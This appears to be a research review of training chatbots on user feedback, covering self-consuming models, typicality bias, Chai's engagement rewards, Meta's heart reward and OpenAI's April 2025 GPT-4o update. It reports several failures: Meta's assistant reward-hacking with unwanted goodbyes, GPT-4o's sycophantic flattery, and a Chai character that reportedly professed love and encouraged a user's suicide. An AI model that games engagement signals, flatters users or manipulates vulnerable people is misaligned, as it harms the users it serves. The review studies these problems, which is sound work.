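Later papers relax the assumption that all users share one fixed preference. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add people who pick dishonestly, for instance because a rival company pays them to. Approval still rises if these picks are positively correlated with ordinary users' tastes, but it may fall or swing back and forth if the correlation is negative.

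In the two-style example, people who picked at random would only slow A's growth. People who always kept B would cancel A's advantage if they made up a sixth of all pickers, since $\frac{5}{6} \times 0.6 = 0.5$, and B would take over if they made up more than that. Mixing in real data doesn't fully solve this. If a third of pickers always kept B and half the data was real, A would settle at 45%, below its share of the real pictures, even though most honest users prefer it.

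Honest users can disagree too. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) suppose that each choice follows one of two conflicting preferences, drawn at random. They prove that if the preferences differ enough and users see many candidates, the outputs favored by each preference survive, in shares close to how often that preference is drawn.

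This differs from the two-style example, where B disappeared despite getting 40% of choices, because the outcome depends on who makes those choices and how many pictures they see. Suppose that 60% of users keep an A whenever they see one, and the other 40% do the same for B. With pairs, the arithmetic is the same as before and B disappears, because B's fans mostly see two A's. With four pictures, they can usually find a B as long as a few remain, and B settles at about 32%. So showing more candidates preserves B if a minority firmly prefers it, but speeds up its loss if everyone merely leans towards A. Overall vote totals don't show which case applies.

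The experiments by Falahati and colleagues were less encouraging than their theorem. They repeated the CIFAR-10 test with classifier scores for different classes standing in for different preferences, and measured variety by the entropy of the classes. Converted into an equivalent number of equally common classes, their results were:

| Preferences | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
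| Two, split 30/70 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 40/60 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 3.0 |
| Five, split evenly | 5.4 |

A preference behind 30% of the choices therefore left almost no trace. The theorem doesn't predict this for clearly opposed tastes. Too few candidates per choice might explain it, but that is a guess. In a simpler simulation with two fairly similar preferences, the model's outputs also lost their variety and settled on a compromise between the two. This resembles Krea's complaint that pooled votes produce pictures that suit nobody in particular.

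### Models that train on each other, and tastes that move

Companies also train on other companies' outputs, either deliberately or because they collect them from the web. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), two models each train partly on the other's outputs, and their users may want different things. With enough real data, both models stabilize. But adding more human picks to one model's training data no longer necessarily makes the models suit their users better, because each model's outputs also carry its own users' tastes into the other.

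The paper's small worked example of a model harming itself in this way isn't convincing, because the calculation assumes a balance point that the two models would move away from under the paper's own update rule. The paper's simulation is better evidence. In it, more curation for one model helped that model whether the two were weakly or strongly linked, but when the link was strong, the extra curation made the other model suit its users less well.

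In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' preferences move a little towards the model's average output after each round. Without real data, any output with a large enough head start, both in the model and in users' preferences, can take over completely. With enough real data, there is only one possible outcome, whatever users liked at the start.

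In the CIFAR-10 test, a simulated user who began by preferring planes ended up with over 95% planes after twenty rounds, and one who began by preferring cats got mostly cats. When 90% of the data was real, the classes stayed nearly even in both cases. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Fixed preferences would have given much the same result, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of shifting preferences.

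If tastes do shift, reflective endorsement becomes a less reliable standard. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants change users' opinions. People who have adapted to a model may sincerely approve of its style when asked a year later, partly because they have seen so little else. A low rate of regret would then be weak evidence that the model had stayed close to what they originally valued.

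### Familiar text gets better ratings

Text adds a more specific suspicion, which is that raters like whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias". Psychologists have long found that people tend to prefer things they have met before, and that they judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. The paper measures how typical an answer is by how probable a base model finds it, meaning a model that has only had pre-training. It then writes the reward as

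$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters give extra credit for typical text.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

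Reinforcement learning then amplifies the bias. Among equally good answers, the optimal new model gives each one a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model tells one coffee joke 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Even if raters find the two equally funny, the more common joke rises to 69% with $\gamma = 2$ and to 88% with $\gamma = 5$.

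This is a bias in the ratings themselves, so a better reward model would only learn it more accurately. But the size of the effect is less certain than the estimates suggest. The researchers measured typicality per token, while the formula for $\gamma$ uses the probability of the whole answer, so one can't insert 0.57 into the formula directly. Typical text may also be clearer, in which case part of what they call bias is a reasonable preference that a correctness rating doesn't capture.

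The variety may survive training. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a coffee joke gave the same pun about getting "mugged" each time. When asked instead for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. In creative writing, this kind of prompt raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Most users presumably don't know to ask this way, so they will keep getting less varied answers.

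### Preference collapse

A minority's taste can also disappear when raters are unbiased and the reward model is perfect. Xiao and colleagues (2024) called this "preference collapse". *Verbalized Sampling* summarises their result as showing that reinforcement learning with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty tends to amplify answers in the majority's style.

If 60% of raters prefer style A to the other, a perfect reward model scores A higher by $\ln 1.5$, and training multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model produces both styles equally often, the optimal model produces A 60% of the time when $\beta = 1$, which matches the raters, but 98% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. If the starting model already produces A 80% of the time, A rises to 86% even when $\beta = 1$.

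Variety shrinks because the training objective is to maximize average reward, not to sample fairly from what people like. The developer could get a varied model from the same ratings by training it differently. Replacing the raters wouldn't help, since any group with a 60/40 split would give the same result.

### How alike are different models?

If preference training makes each model more predictable, different companies' models might also come to sound alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar answers were by the cosine between their embeddings.

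When a model answered the same question several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and question. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. In a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models, one large group compared time to a river and a smaller one to a weaver.

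These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same question would normally be. Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a poor baseline because they share no topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used many of the original answers to measure a fairer one, the similarity between answers that address the same question with different ideas. These pairs had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-question pairs in one of the original tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the apparent similarity comes from answering the same question.

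The retest also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. In the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, 90% used the river metaphor and only 3% used weaving. This may reflect a failure of imagination, or it may reflect human habit, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

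They also tested whether prompts could restore variety, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. The answers became more varied on the embedding measures, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. They didn't test the method from *Verbalized Sampling*, but these results are a reason to check that a prompt which increases measured variety produces new ideas as well as new wording.

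Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may resemble each other because companies draw on the same data sources, or because models' outputs have entered each other's training data, but they don't claim to know the cause. Raters could also contribute. The researchers had 25 people judge each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, which is where a varied model would need the most accurate feedback. They didn't test whether this weaker match makes models more alike.

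Comparing each model before and after post-training is more informative, and *Verbalized Sampling* cites studies in which the finished models' output was less varied than that of their base models. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters, because post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers. That can narrow a model's output before anyone rates it, and rigid chat formats may narrow it further. The cleanest test would train several copies of one fine-tuned model, changing only the preference data.

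### The goblins again

The goblin habit in OpenAI's models is the best-documented case of a habit passing from a model to its successors, but the reward behind it did not come from users. OpenAI's account of the "Nerdy" reward doesn't mention votes or explain what computed the score.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training "goblin" and "gremlin" became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions. Once OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as fine-tuning data, the process became the loop that Ferbach and colleagues describe, except that an automated score or some other judge did the choosing instead of users.

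OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI searched the new model's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The habit probably came from the fine-tuning data, though OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a version of GPT-5.5 trained without them.

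Users played a part, mainly by complaining. In November 2025, some objected that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the company to include them, and it could then trace the habit by searching for the word. A habit of opening with praise would be much harder to find this way, because the words are ordinary and many answers that contain them are good.

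## Chai: training on regenerations and conversation length

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Chai's reward came entirely from how users behaved, unlike the reward behind OpenAI's goblins. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned millions of logged chats into a reward model without paying anybody to judge replies, and tested the results on live users for up to thirty days. The paper is the company's own and is unfinished (one result reads "a further X% improvement"), but few companies have published this much detail.

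### Three labels for a reply

Chai needed to know which replies were engaging, and it tried three ways of guessing. The first was whether the user kept talking. If a user sends $N$ messages in a chat and the chatbot answers each one, reply $i$ gets the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a reply is good if the user sends at least $K$ more messages after it. With $K = 2$, which worked best, a chat of ten messages has eight good replies and two bad ones.

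Under the second label, a reply is good unless the user regenerated it. Under the third, which uses explicit ratings, a reply is good if it received at least a chosen number of stars. Chai asked users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars.

These labels can credit or blame a reply for events that have little to do with it. When a user stops to cook dinner, two replies get labeled "bad". The same happens when a user on the free version wants to continue but has reached the limit of 70 messages a day. The first label nearly always marks a goodbye as bad because it comes at the end of the chat. Heart reactions have the opposite bias, since they reward ending a chat.

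### Four drafts for every message

Chai trained its reward models from GPT-2. The reward model reads the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimates

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, \; u_{1:i}, \; r_{1:i-1})$$

where $u_{1:i}$ are the user's messages so far and $r_{1:i-1}$ are the chatbot's earlier replies. The chatbot itself was GPT-J 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. For each message, the chatbot drafts four replies, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

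Suppose a user writes that it's late and they are going to bed. One draft wishes them a good night, and another has the character confess that there is something it has been meaning to tell them. Logged chats mostly end after the first kind of reply and continue after the second. If the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.7, the app sends the confession. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

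This is best-of-N sampling with $N = 4$. Irvine and colleagues called it a first step and planned to use new conversations to fine-tune the chatbot itself and the reward model in turn.

### What happened in the live tests

For most tests, Chai randomly gave some users the reward model and others the plain chatbot, and compared the average length of their conversations over the next twelve hours. Retention tests took thirty days and used groups of at least 10,000 new users.

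As Chai increased the training set from 62,000 examples to 24 million, the gain in conversation length rose to about 50%, although 14 points of that came from showing the reward model more of each conversation. Every tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a tenfold larger reward model, and the gains hadn't levelled off. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four made conversations another 14% longer, but Chai stayed with four because of the cost and the delay. One extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so their length depends on more than what the chatbot writes.

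The most informative test compared the labels over thirty days. The table gives the change relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerations | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer and that this "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. Those figures come from different tests. The reward model that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 17% longer, and the one that lengthened them most did the least for retention. The gains are also relative, so if 10 out of 100 new users would have come back on day 30 anyway, 13 would have done so with the best reward model.

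The first two rows differ in retention by 12.6 points, about twice the standard error of that difference if the paper's error ranges are standard errors. The difference is probably real, but it comes from one experiment. One possible explanation is that some replies get an answer without being more enjoyable. A question at the end of a message does this because ignoring it feels rude. VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored podcast with Chai's founder mentions engagement-trained AI that starts ending every message with a question, but this is weak evidence about what Chai's models did.

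Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between enjoying a session and finding it hard to stop fits these results fairly well. Still, retention rose under all three labels, so the longer conversations did not drive people away.

### What a regeneration means

People regenerate a reply because they dislike it, are curious what else the character might do, or want a different turn in the story. Chai treats all three as complaints when it labels replies.

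Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 replies are bad. Users regenerate 60 of the bad ones out of annoyance and 45 of the 900 good ones out of curiosity. Then 43% of the regenerated replies were good, compared with 96% of the 895 that users left alone. A regeneration therefore doesn't reliably show that a particular reply was bad, though a reply that users left alone was probably good.

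If users regenerate replies out of curiosity at random, this only slows the reward model's learning. But if surprising replies make users more curious about what else could happen, and so more likely to regenerate, the reward model learns to score surprising replies lower and the chatbot becomes more predictable. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure variety, so it's impossible to tell from their results whether this happened.

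Their retention figures suggest that regenerations on Chai were complaints more often than not, since steering away from replies that users were likely to regenerate brought more people back. The star ratings also support this reading. A reward model that predicted at least two or at least three stars made conversations 9% to 10% longer, while one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect on length. Users had given four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so most of the useful information was in the few they disliked.

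Chai also left some information unused because its labels score each reply separately. When a user regenerates a reply and continues from the second version, the log contains two answers to the same message that can be compared, whereas a thumbs-up applies to only one.

### Complaints in words

Users often explain in their next message what they didn't like about a response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of chats. One came from Chatbot Arena's site, and the other, WildChat, from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. They counted praise as positive feedback, and rephrased requests, corrections and requests for clarification as negative. Feedback made up more than half of users' later messages in longer conversations, and most of it was negative.

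Praise was sometimes misleading. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the praised answers in the Arena data came from "jailbreaks", in which users try to get a model to break its rules and encourage it when it does. Training on that praise would reward the model for giving in. In WildChat, though, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests, so it meant different things on the two sites.

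Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones. Mistral improved. Vicuna's score on short questions did not improve when the data came from Arena, and its score on longer, harder ones fell from 26.0 to 21.3. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and trained models on the rewrites. Training on rewrites that used WildChat's complaints raised Vicuna's score on short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 but lowered its score on hard ones from 28.0 to 23.4. On the hard questions, rewriting from scratch did better than rewriting with the complaint in all four comparisons.

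Some of this noise came from the language model that Liu and colleagues used to find the feedback. On conversations they had labelled in full themselves, the model correctly sorted messages into positive, negative and neither only 55% of the time.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the scoring instead. They had models revise answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Liu and colleagues also relied on automated judges, so they may have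 missed real improvements.

This objection is good but not conclusive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a revision had fixed the problem, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human checker's. They also tested revisions, not training, and before testing they discarded more than half of the complaints because these reflected one person's wishes. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but a model that learned from it to make all pasta vegan would be worse for most people.

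Their experiment also shows roughly how much a bare complaint helps a model fix an error. They planted errors in good answers, then told the models how to fix the error, what the error was, or only that something was wrong. Telling the models how to fix the error raised the share of errors fixed by 9 points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Telling them only that something was wrong raised it by 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. A regeneration indicates at most that something was wrong, and the user may not have been complaining at all.

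### What the tests left out

Irvine and colleagues assume that captivated users talk longer and return more often, which is reasonable for an entertainment app. But someone who returns on day 30 may value the conversations or may be unable to give them up, and the researchers didn't ask users whether they felt better or worse after a month or were glad of the extra time. They also didn't check whether the chatbot's statements were true, which matters more when a lonely person asks a "mentor" for advice than in a fantasy story.

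Even the measure of length leaves out the heaviest use. On 25 October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten or fewer messages, but about 6,400 out of 531,044 had more than 500. A few very long conversations made the average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues counted only those of up to 100 messages. This is a sensible statistical fix, but if a reward model stretched a conversation from 90 messages to 600, it would drop out of the average. The results would therefore underrepresent the people most at risk of depending on the app.

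Chai's later work kept similar measures. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a company paper about mixing several chatbots, concedes that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest", so it also measures the average time each visitor spent on the app.

### Chai's safety record

In March 2023, the month Chai published its results, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) that a man had killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversations with a Chai character named Eliza. His widow told the newspaper she believed he would still be alive without those conversations. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), chat logs she provided showed the chatbot feigning love for him and jealousy of her, and she said it had encouraged him to end his life. He had become very anxious about climate change, and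 a report in the AI Incident Database mentions a history of psychological difficulties.

These reports don't show whether a reward model chose the replies he received, or what would have happened without them. But Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because Chai itself had made the model "more emotional, fun and engaging". People also find it hard to leave a character that professes love and resents the user's wife, and none of Chai's three labels would count against such a character unless users objected.

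Chai quickly added a message offering help when users discussed suicide. Vice's reporters then tested the app and still got harmful answers when they asked for them directly. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (June 2023) lists the company's priorities as safe content, robust systems and transparent operation.

The best later evidence comes from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which required Chai and three other companion services to answer questions about July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* confirms that Chai was by then fine-tuning models on users' conversations, so what users said could affect the models themselves as well as the choice among draft replies. Chai said that it removed harmful material first and penalised toxic outputs during fine-tuning with a "Family Friendly Score". It also used a reward model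 to block harmful replies on the models it hosted. Reward models, which Chai had earlier used to select for longer chats, can therefore also select for safer ones if they are trained on safety labels.

eSafety also found serious gaps. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on safety, no robust age checks, and took no action when it discovered users below its minimum age. The regulator lists it among the services that did not direct users to help after detecting self-harm in their messages. Chai's own answer was that a separate model replied to such messages with resources and tried to calm the situation. eSafety ran no technical tests, so the report leaves this conflict unresolved. Chai has since stopped offering free chats in Australia.

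Meta, a much larger company, has also tuned companion chatbots on engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations, using data from real users and judging new versions by engagement in seven-day A/B tests.

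## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts, used it to train new versions of the assistant, and compared them on live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that hearts rose by up to 28%. The assistant also began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, whereas Chai's reward for longer chats had penalized goodbyes.

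### Why hearts

Han and colleagues concede that choosing a signal often starts from "vibes". They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to satisfaction over time. People leave hearts on only about 0.1% of replies, but Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that almost a billion people used Meta AI every month, so even a rare reaction produces a lot of data.

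To check the link between reactions and satisfaction, the researchers looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They used logistic regression to relate this to the share of first-day replies that each user had reacted to, controlling for the user's number of prompts and image requests. Users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

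Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. If 20% of new users return (an invented figure), the odds are 0.25. Raising them by 8% gives 0.27, or a return rate of 21.3%.

All three links are statistically significant, but the paper gives no error ranges, so hearts may not be a better sign than thumbs-up. The regression also doesn't establish that hearts cause people to return, since someone who already enjoys the assistant is more likely both to leave a heart and to come back.

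### Training the reward model

Like Chai's, the reward model takes a reply and up to ten turns of recent conversation as input, but it estimates the chance that the reply will get a heart. At the natural rate, a million examples would contain only about 1,000 hearts. The researchers raised the share to 10%, or 100,000 hearts, roughly as many as users leave on 100 million replies. This makes the predicted chance of a heart much too high, because it multiplies the odds by about 111. The multiplier is the same for every reply, so it shouldn't change which replies score highest.

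On later conversations, the reward model scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one 85% of the time. But the two replies usually come from different conversations, and hearts are more common in certain kinds of chat, such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. A model can therefore do well partly by recognising the kind of chat, which doesn't help it choose between two replies to the same message.

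A second test avoids this problem. The researchers had ten earlier versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts when Meta had tried it on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, but that would still be high enough for Meta to identify a version that would get fewer hearts before releasing it.

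The reward model gave low scores to proper refusals because people seldom leave a heart when the assistant turns down a request. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward. The reward model was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

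### Three versions and a live test

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3, the same as safety, in the "aggressive" version. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

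| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The share of replies that received a heart rose 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%, which is about one more heart per 3,600 replies. Someone who got 20 replies a day would leave one extra heart about every six months.

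The paper's 95% range is 19 to 37 extra hearts per 100,000 replies for the aggressive version and 1 to 19 for the moderate version. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. A wider range would still exclude zero for the aggressive version, but it might not for the moderate version.

Such a small absolute change could still matter if each heart stood for many satisfied people who didn't bother to react. Retention would have been an obvious check, since its link with retention was a main reason for choosing the heart. The paper doesn't report retention for the three versions. The regression offers little reason to expect a visible change. If hearts themselves brought people back, a rise of 0.028 percentage points would multiply the odds of returning by

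$$1.08^{\,0.028/10} \approx 1.0002$$

The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter. The baseline leads the aggressive version by 0.25 points, which means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer it about 52% of the time, so the loss was modest in both cases. According to the paper's summary, the gain was "up to" 28% while helpfulness and safety were maintained, but the aggressive version, which had the 28% gain, also lost the most helpfulness.

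The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks. A sentiment classifier confirmed this shift in tone. The length of replies barely changed. When a user said thanks, the baseline reply wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a reply with a high heart score wished them a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity".

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. In relationship support especially, people react before they have tried the advice.

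The paper doesn't report whether Meta kept either of the heart-trained versions. The assistant no longer runs on Llama 3, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that it was running on a newer model called Muse Spark.

### How the assistant learned to say goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The labels recorded the hearts but not whether the user was already leaving, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly.

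During training, the assistant wrote four candidate replies to a prompt, and the researchers used the highest-scoring one to update it. A warm farewell was more likely to score highest, whether or not the user wanted to stop. Farewells became more common over about 10,000 training steps. In one high-scoring reply, the assistant said hello to a returning user who had greeted it, told them it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

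The repeated goodbyes were most common when a message was unclear or contained no definite request. This may be partly because each reward had its own set of training prompts, so when the heart reward scored replies to a vague message, the helpfulness reward didn't score them.

Follow-up questions also fell by about half in both heart-trained versions. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline asked what was on their mind. A reply with a higher heart score offered encouragement and a list of resources but didn't ask. Han and colleagues list the moderate version as showing no visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. But it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked about half as many questions, so it seems to have had a milder form of the same behavior.

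Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give a formula that makes the mistake easy to see. They write a recorded reaction as

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the reply and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to react at all. A heart needs both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users like 60% of ordinary replies and 60% of farewells, but leave a heart on one in 600 of the ordinary replies they like and one in 300 of the farewells. Hearts then appear on 0.1% of ordinary replies and 0.2% of farewells, although users like both equally.

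Wang and colleagues propose estimating the two factors separately and report that this produces more accurate reward models. However, they tested the method on simulated reactions, and their proof that it is unbiased assumes correct estimates of how likely each reply is to belong to each combination of liking and reacting. Only the product of the two factors can be estimated from hearts alone, so Meta would probably need outside evidence, such as a survey, to find out how much users like being told goodbye.

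The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% gain. The aggressive version produced about 2,080 more replies with "bye" per 100,000 than the baseline. If each was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, they would add about 2 percentage points of the 28% gain. Unwanted goodbyes presumably get hearts less often than that. Warm closings without the word "bye" may have added more, but much of the rise probably came from the general change in tone, which is harder to count and can't be found by searching for one word.

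The researchers' practical remedy was to lower the weight on hearts. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. The model would then be rewarded for saying goodbye when the user was clearly leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

### Users or paid annotators

Han and colleagues argue that ordinary training aims at the wrong target, because paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines while users have their own goals and values. The live test gives this some support. The baseline was trained only on annotators' judgements, and adding users' hearts produced replies that users responded to more warmly. Annotators had apparently missed or undervalued something, and a stranger reading a transcript is poorly placed to judge whether a reply was comforting.

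The fall in helpfulness isn't decisive evidence against hearts, because the score predicts what annotators would prefer, and the paper questions their judgement. If annotators undervalue warmth, a slightly lower score might reflect an improvement. But probably few users want a farewell in reply to a greeting. A follow-up survey of users in each group would have tested the researchers' case without relying on annotators or hearts.

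Hearts also represent users unevenly. They come from people who like to react, mostly in emotional conversations, but the reward model changes the tone for everybody, including people who only want to convert a recipe to metric. The researchers acknowledge that hearts are a proxy for satisfaction, and they needed the annotators' helpfulness and safety rewards to constrain it. Their results support adding a small amount of user feedback to paid judgements much better than they support replacing those judgements with user feedback.

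Nie and colleagues, another team at Meta, were more cautious. For the company's social chatbots, they trained models to predict five user signals, including hearts, but kept only the two that predicted thumbs-up and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They used these to help select training examples and judged such models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Thumbs-up had the same bias towards endings as hearts. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to clarifying questions, so the model predicting thumbs-up came to favour long answers over questions.

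Over-optimisation was still possible even though Nie and colleagues used trained annotators as their main source of reward. A preference model trained on user traffic scored version 12 of their chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement depth, their measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9% in the live test.

Hearts might work better as one signal among many. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. The model predicts 39 user behaviors, such as voicing an insight, complaining or returning within some number of days, and the developers can count each one for or against a reply. In simulated conversations, rewarding only the predicted chance of a return raised predicted retention less than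 half as much as rewarding a mix of 26 signals. Rewarding only agreement made simulated users sound less distressed but write shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that these users were disclosing less, not feeling better. A reward model that predicts a single reaction can't reveal such a side effect. In a live test, a version trained on several signals improved retention, though someone at the company still had to decide how much weight to give each signal.

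## ChatGPT: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After a small test, it began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, to everyone who used ChatGPT's default model, whereas Meta tried its heart reward on randomly chosen groups of users. Four days later, OpenAI started withdrawing the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI published two explanations, and reporters later collected accounts from employees.

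### What OpenAI blames on votes

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its longer explanation, OpenAI mainly blamed the combination, which it believed had weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. About the ratings, it said only that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and that this had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

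The business-plan example shows how two changes that look harmless separately can together reverse the ranking of two answers. The main reward put the candid answer one point ahead, and adding the vote reward at half weight cut that lead to 0.10. Suppose another change favours the agreeable answer by 0.2 points. Alone, it would leave the candid answer 0.8 ahead, but combined with the vote reward it would put the agreeable answer 0.1 ahead. A developer who tested each change separately would see the candid answer score higher both times.

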